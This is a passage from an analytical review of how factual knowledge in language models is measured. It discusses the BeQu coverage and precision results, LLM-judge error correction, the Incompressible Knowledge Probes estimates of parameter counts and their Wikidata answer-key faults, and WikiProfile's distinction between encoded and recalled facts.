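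Coverage therefore depends partly on how much a model tends to write. In a comparison of nine OpenAI models, F1 rose overall from 13.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44.3% for GPT-5.5, but it fell from 41.7% for GPT-5.1 to 23.4% for its successor, GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have lost half of its predecessor's knowledge. Precision stayed high throughout, and nearly all of the drop was in coverage.

Asking for more facts increases coverage up to a point. GPT-5.4 covered 20.7% of the reference triples when the prompt suggested 5 to 10 facts for popular subjects, and 27.9% when it suggested 33 to 66. Suggesting 100 to 200 did not raise coverage further. Coverage was also higher for popular subjects, rising from 24.2% for the entities with the fewest Wikidata statements to 38.7% for those with the most, while precision hardly changed.

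### Answers in a fixed vocabulary

GPTKB's prompt lets a model name properties as it likes, which makes the triples hard to match to Wikidata. Giordano and Razniewski tested prompts that require the vocabulary of Wikidata or of Schema.org, a set of terms that websites use to label their content. In one version of each, the prompt only names the vocabulary. In the other it also gives a list of permitted properties. These are the results for DeepSeek V3.2:

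| Prompt | Triples per entity | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 38 | 56.7% | 26% |
| Schema.org, no list | 64 | 57.8% | 23% |
| Schema.org, with list | 15 | 75.0% | 13% |
| Wikidata, no list | 178 | 49.5% | 16% |
| Wikidata, with list | 10 | 71.5% | 11% |

The lists raised precision by about 15 to 18 points and cut coverage by half or more. Naming the vocabulary alone had no such effect on precision. (A few runaway answers, one with more than 4,000 triples, inflate the average of 178.) GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern with Wikidata's list, as its precision rose from 70.9% to 82.5% and its coverage fell from about 25% to 13%. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, because its coverage was only about 6% with the open prompt and did not fall further.

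Coverage is lower with a fixed list of properties because the model cannot state a fact for which the list has no property. Precision may be higher because the lists contain common properties, and documents are most likely to confirm facts of that kind. It could also be higher because a fixed vocabulary makes a model more accurate about any given fact, but showing this would require comparing the same facts with and without the list.

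Research on output formats addresses a different problem, in which the task stays the same and only the form of the answer changes. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reports that requiring an exact structure lowered Claude 3 Haiku's score on school mathematics from 87.0% to 23.4% but hardly affected Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), requesting a structured format changed the accuracy of three models by −5.7 to +3.4 points. Blocking every output that broke the format lowered their accuracy by 1.2 to 25.3 points.

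### Invented entities and missing people

BeQu also includes 100 invented entities, for which the right answer is an empty list. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea earlier. It explains that researchers rarely know what a model was trained on, but that no training document can describe something that does not exist, so the model must have made up any description it gives.

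The first version of BeQu, from spring 2026, had ten such entities, including the Valdora Strait, the Helios Prize for Digital Arts and the U-Bahn Dresden, an underground railway. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for any of them. DeepSeek V3.2 returned 131 triples about four of them, and Llama 4 Scout returned 32 about seven. Ten entities are too few for reliable rates. BeQu also counts every triple as an error, even a less serious one such as placing the U-Bahn Dresden in Dresden, which a reader could infer from the name.

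GPT-5.4 also returned nothing for many real people. In a comparison of ten types of entity, with 100 entities each, it gave an empty answer for 32 of the 100 persons. Its F1 was 23.2% for persons, the lowest of the ten types, and 54.2% for events. The empty answers explain part of this gap. If each person counts equally, GPT-5.4's coverage of 13.5% for all persons corresponds to about 20% for the 68 it described:

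13.5% / 0.68 ≈ 20%

That is still only half its 39.6% coverage for events. Persons were also the weakest type for DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. A model may return an empty answer because it has no facts about the person or because it leaves out facts in which it has low confidence, and BeQu cannot distinguish these cases. The effect of abstention on scores comes up again with Incompressible Knowledge Probes.

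### Testing the judge

The judge in the main experiments, Google's open model Gemma 4 26B, agreed with people in 80% of cases. Agreement alone is little help in judging how accurate the average scores are, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Min and colleagues saw this with their automatic checkers for FActScore. One came within half a point of the human score for ChatGPT, while another, which used the same model but a different method, was 17 points too high.

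Giordano and Razniewski therefore looked for errors in each direction. They submitted reference triples to the precision check as if a model had written them. They also made false triples by replacing the object of a Wikipedia triple with the object of another entity's triple that had the same property.

| Triples submitted | Number | Judged supported |
|---|---|---|
| From Wikipedia | 7,479 | 91.5% |
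| From Wikipedia, with the object replaced | 3,065 | 2.2% |
| All reference triples, from Wikipedia and the web | 45,312 | 64.1% |

The judge accepted most of Wikipedia's triples and almost none of the corrupted ones. But the corrupted triples may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes. A randomly substituted birthplace is often far off, while one model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's year of birth as 1977 instead of 1970.

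If the two error rates are known, a standard formula can correct the measured precision. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges:

corrected precision = (p − f) / (t − f)

Here p is the measured precision, t is the share of true statements that the judge accepts, and f is the share of false statements that it accepts. With t = 0.915 and f = 0.022, GPT-5.4's precision rises from 84.4% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 64.0% to 69%.

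This assumes that the true statements in a model's answer are as easy to confirm as Wikipedia's triples. With t = 0.641, from the last row of the table, Gemini 3 Flash's corrected precision would be almost 100%, and GPT-5.4's would be an impossible 133%. GPT-5.4's statements must therefore be easier to confirm than the average reference triple. The true value of t probably differs between models, and it should be lower for those that state more obscure facts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that applying one correction to several models can reverse their ranking.

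The 64.1% is also an imperfect measure of t. Only 56.2% of the triples from the web passed the check, and Giordano and Razniewski give two main reasons. Sometimes the program failed to find the right passage, so the judge rejected a true triple. In other cases, the triple was garbled or off topic. The first problem makes precision too low, because the judge can reject a model's true statements for the same reason.

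The second problem makes coverage too low, because the reference contains triples that no good answer would include. In the extreme case, where every rejected triple was worthless and the models covered none of them, Gemini 3 Flash's coverage would rise from 34.9% of all triples to about 54% of the usable ones, and GPT-5.4's from 26.4% to about 41%. Both models would still have missed a large part of the usable triples. The real figures are probably lower, since many of the rejected triples are true.

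The judge causes little of this shortfall when the wording matches. When given the reference triples themselves as the answer, it counted 92.9% of them as covered. It can be too strict about paraphrases. One model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length, but the judge did not count the reference triple that calls it a "branch line" as covered.

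### When the evidence is a sample of the web

Across all 20 models, the judge marked 24.2% of the sampled statements as neutral and 11.5% as contradicted. Both count against precision, but a neutral verdict means only that the ten passages neither supported nor contradicted the statement. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, a locality of Kolkata. The verdict was neutral because the passages mentioned only Kolkata.

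Excluding neutral statements, which the passages neither confirm nor contradict, would raise GPT-5.4's precision from 84.4% to 92.6% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 64.0% to 87.9%. These higher figures are too high because, as with LLMpedia, neutral statements can include invented details. The increase is larger for Gemini 3 Flash because its long answers contain many neutral statements.

More documents would settle some of these cases. Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 200 web pages for each of 100 entities and found that the first 20 contained, on average, 41% of the information in the full set. A model's statement may be true but appear only on the remaining pages. Coverage has the same limitation, since it is calculated from the facts in about 20 pages rather than everything known about the entity.

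People who checked similar methods also found more errors among rejected claims than among accepted ones. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, had checked against web search results. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that gave long answers.

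Human checkers can make the same mistake. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims that their workers had marked as unsupported and found that three were marked wrongly. One was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia confirms on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's.

Precision figures from different tests are therefore hard to compare. Jafari and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on 183 people from FActScore, with Wikipedia as the source, and measured a precision of only 13.3%. Min and colleagues had found 58.3% for the older ChatGPT. Such a large gap more likely comes from how each study selected and judged its evidence than from a decline in the models.

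Giordano and Razniewski argue that BeQu's rankings are still robust because every model is checked against the same documents. This holds only if gaps in the documents affect all models about equally, and models that state more obscure facts are probably penalized more. In Amatya and colleagues' test, switching from web pages to Wikipedia also changed the order of the models. BeQu's own ranking changed between spring and autumn 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fifth and Gemini 3 Flash rose from third to first. The spring ranking used Llama 4 Scout as the judge and a smaller sample of entities. The models' answers were also new in autumn, so the change of judge may explain only part of the difference.

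## Incompressible Knowledge Probes and errors in Wikidata

When a company does not publish a model's parameter count, outsiders usually estimate it from the model's price and speed, and can easily be wrong by a factor of two. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tries to estimate the count from the number of obscure facts a model can reproduce.

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, 200 in each. One question in level 1 is about the capital of Norway, and one in level 7 is about which country has a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). Li set the levels with six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the level of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, or to level 7 if none does.

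Of the 1,400 questions, 557 come from Wikidata and are mostly about founding years and places. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. GPT-5 wrote 401 questions, which are mostly easy because a model cannot write reliable questions about facts it does not know. Li wrote the remaining 97 by hand or took them from earlier versions of the test. Every question at the three hardest levels comes from Wikidata or is about a researcher. Li therefore audited the Wikidata questions, and the results matter for any test that uses Wikidata as its answer key.

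### From stored bits to parameters

If a museum could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, naming the right year takes about 9 bits of information, because 2⁹ is 512. A model can rarely work out the year from other facts, so it has to store those bits. Li calls such facts "incompressible". Better training can, however, fit skills such as arithmetic into fewer parameters.

Studies that Li cites estimate that a language model can store between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. If a model has stored F facts of b bits each, and a parameter holds c bits, the number of parameters N has a lower bound:

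N ≥ F × b / c

At 9 bits per founding year, a model that had memorised a billion of them would need at least 4.5 billion parameters if each parameter stored 2 bits, or 2.5 billion if each stored 3.6 bits. But the 1,400 questions contain only about 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each, so the bound alone cannot give a useful estimate of a model's size from this test. The bound explains why larger models can store more facts, but Li's estimates come from comparing closed models with open ones of known size.

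### The fitted line

Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A model's accuracy is the average of its scores on the seven levels, and a wrong answer counts the same as a refusal. The line that best fits the results is:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in N. The fit has an R² of 0.910, so the logarithm of N accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

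To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for N. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%:

log₁₀(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67, so N ≈ 4,700 billion

The 90% prediction interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, a factor of about 3.2 in either direction from the estimate. The interval is wide because a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in size. A model that scores 8 points above the line gets an estimate about 3.2 times too high.

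Li also left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. But there is little data to compare with the largest closed models, since the only open models in the test with a trillion parameters or more are DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi models.

Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the number of parameters needed for a given score had halved every 3.5 months, as other researchers estimate for general capability, accuracy would have risen by about 1.29 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, repeated this analysis in several ways on the first version of the test and reached the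 same conclusion. The result supports Li's claim that facts are hard to compress, and it makes it reasonable to compare old and new models on a single line relating accuracy to size.

### The audit of the Wikidata questions

Li checked the Wikidata questions at levels 5 to 7, the three hardest, against Wikipedia and other sources. There are 341 of these questions. Li gives the number as 557, which is the total for all seven levels.

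Some questions had wrong answers because the values in Wikidata were wrong. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gives 2017. Other values were out of date. Wikidata still listed Roku's headquarters as Los Gatos, although the company moved to San Jose in 2019. For Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I*, Wikidata named the foundry as the creator.

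The most common fault was an ambiguous name, which affected about 12% of the obscure Wikidata questions. For example, "In what year was Putnam founded?" was meant to be about a town in Connecticut, but it could also refer to Putnam County in Florida. Wikidata gives the two places different identifiers, so the ambiguity appears only when a program turns the item into a question using only its name.

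Many people would reject Wikidata's answers to questions about disputed territory. Wikidata places Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it. Wikidata places Cape Plaka, in Crimea, in Ukraine, although Russia has occupied Crimea since 2014. A model that names another country may know as much about the place as one that gives Wikidata's answer.

Not every fault came from Wikidata. Li's program stored 1905 as the founding year of the George Eastman Museum, apparently the year its building was constructed, while Wikidata correctly had 1947. Some questions also had several right answers. For example, the Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders.

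Li corrected 4 answers, reworded 64 questions and replaced 51. Most of the rewording added a detail such as a country or region, as in "the town of Putnam in Connecticut". Such details can make a question easier. About 30% of the level 7 candidates with an added detail turned out to belong at level 5.

### How often Wikidata is wrong about obscure subjects

Before the audit, every Wikidata question at levels 6 and 7 was about a founding year. To add variety, Li drew new candidates about rivers, films, sculptures and other subjects, and checked the obscure ones on the web. Li reports that 33% to 46% of these failed, though Li's counts for each round are closer to the lower figure. In the four main rounds with varied facts, 36 of 108 candidates failed.

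This does not mean that a third of Wikidata's statements about obscure subjects are wrong, because a candidate could also fail over an unclear name or a territorial dispute. The way Li assigned levels also concentrated the faults in the sample. If Wikidata has the wrong year, a model that knows the right one gets no credit, so the question looks harder than it is and tends to end up at level 7. When Li corrected wrong answers and tested the landmarks again, all the corrected questions moved from level 7 to level 5.

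One round shows how large this effect could be. Li drew 250 candidates, of which 228 were usable and 29 reached level 7. Eight of the 29 (28%) failed the web check. If the other 199 had no faults, the rate for all usable candidates would be 8 in 228, or about 4%. Some of the 199 probably were faulty, because a model can get a faulty question "right" by repeating an outdated value, but the overall rate could still be far below 28%.

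The pass rates also differed widely between properties:

| Property | Passed the web check | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | none |
| Founding year | about 95% | the program picked the wrong date |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | disputed territory |
| Film director | 67–100% | several films with one title |
| Founder | 75% | an organisation instead of a person |
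| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | the foundry instead of the sculptor |
| Screenwriter | 50% | the author of the story instead |
| Headquarters | 25% | out of date |

Li made only about 120 web checks, so most of these figures are based on about a dozen facts and could be far off. The general pattern is still plausible, because a company can move its headquarters, which an editor then has to update in Wikidata, while a river's mouth stays in the same place. Paintings were almost unusable at the hardest levels because so many obscure ones share titles like "Madonna and Child".

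*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) reports fewer wrong values in a different kind of test. A program writes questions that describe an entity without naming it and ask for a calculation, such as the air pressure at the top of Mount Fuji. It takes its facts from Wikidata and several specialised databases. Human checkers found faults in 86 of 354 questions. In 30 of these, a database value was wrong or out of date, and in 24 the description was ambiguous. But 22 of the 30 bad values were in questions about finance, where figures come from company filings and change every quarter. Outside finance, only 8 of 250 questions (about 3%) had a bad value. Many of the subjects were also well known; the mountains and cities, for instance, generally had articles in at least 20 language editions of Wikipedia.

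Other studies have looked for faults in Wikidata rather than in test questions. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) found duplicate items, missing statements, and errors in how editors classify items. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) confirmed classification errors in several domains, including subclass links that are too general. Such errors can also affect a knowledge test. Li's program finds museums and bridges by their class, so it will miss a museum that editors have put in the wrong class. If Wikidata has two items for one museum, a check for shared names may flag a clear question. Researchers are also testing whether language models can find errors in knowledge bases, as in the FactCheck benchmark.

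### When faults in the answer key matter

After the audit, Li ran an automatic check for shared names on the whole test. It flagged 88 questions, 59 about researchers and 29 from Wikidata. Removing these and one question with a known wrong answer raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910 and narrowed the prediction interval from a factor of 3.45 to 3.20. The estimates for frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading companies, changed by less than 5%.

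The estimates hardly changed because faulty questions lower the scores of open and closed models alike. Suppose that a share e of the questions at every level is faulty, so that no model gets credit for them. If a model's accuracy would otherwise be A, it is now (1 − e) × A. The slope α and the intercept β of the fitted line shrink by the same factor, which then cancels out:

log₁₀(N) = ((1 − e)A − (1 − e)β) / ((1 − e)α) = (A − β) / α

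With 10% faulty questions, GPT-5.5 would score 74.3% instead of 82.6%, but its estimated size would still be 4.7 trillion parameters.

The faults matter if the aim is to measure how much a model knows. If a third of the questions at a level are faulty, a score of 20% means the model answered 30% of the sound ones correctly. The faults also distort comparisons between subjects. A model could seem to know less about companies than about rivers only because Wikidata's records of company headquarters are out of date.

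The cancellation also fails if the faults affect some models more than others. If Wikidata lists a company's former headquarters, an older model may get credit for giving that city, while a newer one is marked wrong for giving the current one. Removing the 89 questions does not test for this, because nearly all of them had unclear names rather than wrong values.

The scoring rule affected the estimates much more than the flagged questions did. In the first version of the test, Li deducted a point for each wrong answer but counted any level with a negative score as zero. This raised the scores of small models that guessed a lot, which flattened the line and increased the estimates for large models. It also contradicted the paper's description of the scoring, which allowed negative level scores. Sturb and LawrenceC removed the minimum of zero and dropped 131 questions that they considered ambiguous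 or wrong. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. In a reply to their post, Li calculated that the minimum alone had raised the estimate from 1.9 to 8.8 trillion, and accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version, which deducts nothing for wrong answers, gives 4.7 trillion.

### Questions that larger models miss

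Li dropped a question if a smaller landmark model answered it correctly and a larger one did not, which happened with about 15% of the candidates. Li's reason is that such questions are usually ambiguous. Some surely are, but a smaller model may also answer correctly where a larger one fails because their training data differed. Dropping those questions removes evidence against the idea that knowledge depends on size, so it could overstate how well the line fits.

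The effect on the landmarks is easy to calculate. If every question follows the rule, the smallest landmark answers all of level 1 and nothing else, which gives it an accuracy of 1/7. The next one answers levels 1 and 2, for an accuracy of 2/7, and so on. The actual scores are close to these values:

| Landmark | Parameters | Accuracy under the rule | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14.3% | 17.0% |
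| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 28.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 57.1% | 54.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not published | 85.7% | 85.6% |

A line through the "under the rule" values for the five open landmarks rises by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 points of Li's line, so the selection of questions largely determines the result for these five models. Li excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from the size estimates for this reason, but keeps the five open landmarks among the 93 models used to fit the 15.9-point line.

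Li points out that the line also predicts landmarks left out of the fit, but this does not solve the problem, because those landmarks had already helped to select the questions. The other 88 open models are better evidence, since the rule does not force them onto the line and most are still fairly close to it. The rule may still move them closer to the line indirectly, because a question on which size and knowledge disagree for the landmarks may do the same for other models.

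SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, offers a partial check because Li did not help select its questions. For ten open models with published scores, the logarithm of model size explains 90% of the variation on SimpleQA and 99% on Li's test. Li's selection of questions therefore does not fully account for the link between size and factual knowledge. It may explain some of the closer fit on Li's test, but ten models are too few to tell how much. Putting the dropped questions back and fitting the line again would test this directly.

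The rule is also poor at removing questions for which Wikidata has the wrong answer. If Wikidata has the wrong year and every landmark misses the question, the results still fit the expected order, so the question stays in the test at level 7.

### Refusals and guesses

A model that declines to answer gets no credit for facts it may know. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The newer model refused 85% of the level 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older one. Li thinks most of the difference in scores comes from refusals. That is likely, but the newer model may also know less.

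DeepSeek V4 Pro provides clearer evidence, because Li tested the same parameters with and without reasoning before the answer:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Correct at level 5 | Wrong at level 5 | Refused at level 5 | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 34% | 2% | 64% | 181 billion |
| With reasoning | 84% | 12% | 4% | 2.2 trillion |

Its actual size is 1.6 trillion parameters. Reasoning cannot add a museum's founding year to the parameters, so the model must have stored many of the facts it refused to state. But across 30 such pairs, reasoning raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points because it refused more often.

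Deducting points for wrong answers favours models that refuse over models that guess. Li recalculated the estimates with different deductions, refitting the line each time and counting negative levels as zero:

| Points deducted per wrong answer | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| 0.5 | 1.5 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
| 1 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
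| 2 | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

GPT-4.1 almost always answers and Claude Opus 4.7 often refuses, so which one appears larger depends on how much is deducted for wrong answers. R² stays between 0.91 and 0.94 whatever the deduction, so the fit gives little reason to prefer one rule. Li deducts nothing because that leaves fewer settings to adjust, and treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

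Without a deduction for wrong answers, guessing can raise a model's score. At level 7, GPT-5.5 scored 20% and SmolLM2-360M, an open model with only 360 million parameters, scored 18%. The small model never refused to answer, and it is very unlikely to know nearly as many obscure facts as GPT-5.5. Half of the level 7 questions are about researchers, and naming the right field earns half a point even without a paper or other evidence. A model can therefore earn points by guessing a common field such as computer security.

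### Names and founding years

Earlier tests had found that models know more about popular subjects, but Li's results suggest that popularity helps with some facts much more than with others. Li compared questions that ask for an entity's name with questions that ask for its founding year. The table groups the entities by how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article about them and gives the average accuracy across models:

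| Language editions | Questions | Name | Founding year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% |

Names were better known in every group, and the gap was widest for the most prominent entities. Li attributes this to how many training documents state the particular fact. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Models also did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on those of towns. Li suggests that citations and bibliographies spread information about journals, while a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article.

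Li could not count the relevant training documents, so this explanation remains untested. Page views give it some indirect support. For 78 questions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with views of the English Wikipedia article, and the number of language editions added nothing further. For the full set of Wikidata questions, the correlation between accuracy and the number of language editions was 0.50. But page views measure interest in the whole subject, not how often texts mention its founding year.

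The results for researchers fit the same explanation. Citation counts and a related measure, the h-index, together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised a researcher. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations in Li's data, probably because many web pages mention FlashAttention, a widely used method that Dao helped to develop. Only 18% of models recognised Dan Suciu, a database researcher with 24,000 citations.

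The answer key may account for some of the gap between names and years. Old and famous places often have more than one defensible founding date. Sturb and LawrenceC give the example of the University of Oxford, which had teaching by 1096 but received a royal charter only in 1248. A model that has learned both dates can still be marked wrong if it gives the one missing from the answer key. The group of most prominent entities is also small, and its name and year questions may be about different entities. Asking for both the name and the year of each entity, and accepting every defensible date, would show how much of the gap is due to missing knowledge.

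## WikiProfile and facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that gives the wrong founding year for a museum may never have stored the year, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. Most knowledge tests count both cases as missing knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research built WikiProfile, a test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, to try to tell the two cases apart. They had 13 models answer both directly and after generating some reasoning, which they call "thinking".

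### Encoded facts and known facts

A fact in WikiProfile links two entities in a Wikipedia passage. The subject is the entity that comes first, and the object comes later. One passage is about the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of the band Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Six tasks test this fact:

| Task | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
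| Completion | The passage, cut off just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question (two wordings) | Only a question about who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question (two wordings) | Only a question about which band Paterson formed with the other three | Love and Money |

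The model responds to each task eight times, and an LLM judge marks the responses. If c responses are correct and i are incorrect, the grade for the task is:

g = c / (c + i)

Refusals and partly right answers do not count. A model passes a task if g is above 0.5. A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks that supply the passage, and known if the model passes all four questions without the passage.

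Calderon and colleagues argue that reproducing a fact once, in a setting like the training text, is enough to show that the model has stored it, while real knowledge should not depend on the wording or direction of a question. They allow reasoning on the four questions but not on the tasks with the passage, where reasoning could help a model work out an answer it had not stored.

### Facts from text instead of triples

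The team drew the facts from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 sampled Wikipedia pages and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out entities that could serve as answers. Each answer had to be hard to guess, unlikely to change, and the only one that fits the text before it. In the instructions, "South Africa" is an example of a bad answer for the home country of the airline Airlink, because the passage has just mentioned Johannesburg.

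Gemini then wrote the questions and used Google Search to look for other correct answers. If any question about a fact failed this check, the whole fact was discarded. Finally, the researchers reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same task, and removed 43 of them.

Because the facts come from text, they need not fit a Wikidata property. For example, one question is about the condition that left Erika Nordby without a heartbeat for two hours. The method also avoids errors in Wikidata, but it favours facts that have a unique answer in both directions. "Who was born in Florence?" would not qualify because it has many answers. Some reverse questions need an extra detail to make the answer unique, such as "Which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" A model may answer this question from the director's name alone.

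### Results for 13 models

Each fact falls into one of five profiles. The table shows their shares for three of the models:

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
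| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, however, they had encoded but could not recall about 25% to 33% of all the facts. GPT-5.2 had encoded 92%. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% for the smallest to 23% for the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models now make most of their errors because they cannot recall facts they have stored.

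Recall was worst for rare facts and reverse questions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%.

Reasoning narrowed both gaps to 12.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2 points for GPT-5. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

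### "At least one" against "all four"

The definitions make it much easier for a fact to count as encoded than as known. Suppose that a model passes every task, with or without the passage, independently with a probability of 0.9:

share encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

share known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

This 33-point gap looks like a recall problem, but the questions in this example are no harder than the tasks with the passage.

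Real tasks are not independent, because a model that passes one question about a fact will usually pass the others too. This makes the effect smaller without removing it. Suppose instead that a model passes every task for half of the facts, and passes each task with a probability of 0.7 for the other half:

share encoded = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.3²) = 95.5%

share known = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 62.0%

GPT-5's actual figures are 95.3% and 61.8%, so the rules alone could produce a gap as large as GPT-5's even if the passage gave no help. They probably don't explain all of it, since GPT-5 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when the same rule applied to both. The pass rate for each task would show how much the passage helps.

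The reverse questions account for about half of GPT-5's gap. GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of its encoded facts, and at least one direct or reverse question for about 35%. The direct questions make the fairest comparison because they have the same answers as the tasks with the passage.

The rules also exaggerate differences between rare and popular facts. If the pass rate on every task falls from 95% to 85%, and the tasks are independent, the share of facts counted as encoded falls by only 2 points, from 99.8% to 97.8%, while the share counted as known falls by 29 points, from 81% to 52%. So even if rare facts were harder on every task, we would expect a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall. Gains from reasoning look larger for the same reason.

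The evidence from reasoning has a similar weakness. An encoded fact may lack the "known" label only because the model failed a single question. For a fact that is not encoded, the model failed both tasks with the passage, so the fact is probably harder. Reasoning would probably recover more of the easier facts. Still, the recovered facts, like those that DeepSeek V4 Pro stated only after reasoning, are good evidence that models store more than they state directly.

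### Does the passage give the answer away?

When a task includes the passage, a model could also pass by inferring the answer from it instead of remembering it. The passages have a median length of 100 words. The one about Love and Money names the other three founders and makes clear that a bassist's name comes next. That is not enough to guess "Bobby Paterson", but similar clues might be enough to guess a place or a date.

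Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had encoded only 14.3% of the facts by this test, so most passages do not make the answer obvious. A larger model knows more about related subjects and could guess better. Running the same tasks on facts that became public after a model's training data ends would show how often the model can pass without having stored the answer.

The high rates of encoding also apply only to facts from Wikipedia, which most models have probably been trained on many times. They are weak evidence of how well models encode obscure facts, on which even GPT-5.5 did poorly in Incompressible Knowledge Probes.

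### The robustness checks

Calderon and colleagues tried different pass marks, up to a grade of 0.99, and still found that the leading models had encoded nearly all the facts and that more than 10% were known only with reasoning. Three ways of handling refusals and partly right answers gave similar results, with Gemini 3 Pro's share of directly known facts staying between 72.4% and 74.3%. A second judge, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. Eight responses per task kept the sampling error on each task's pass rate within about half a point.

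They also ran 104 statistical tests for an effect of wording and found none, whereas early tests on BERT did find one. But the 104 tests compare overall success rates. A model could succeed on 85% of the facts with each wording but fail on different facts each time, which would widen the gap between "at least one" and "all four". None of the checks uses the same rule for both encoding and knowledge.

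### How reasoning helps recall

It is less obvious why reasoning should help a model name a bassist than why it helps with a calculation. It may only make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. This seems to have happened with most of the Gemma 3 models. When prompted to reason step by step, they were more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right consistently. Models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right more consistently when they reasoned, which greater variety cannot explain.

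In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning lets models reach answers they almost never give directly. Related facts that a model writes down while reasoning can help it recall the one it needs. However, a made-up fact in the reasoning makes a made-up final answer more likely. Choosing reasoning without such errors improved accuracy.

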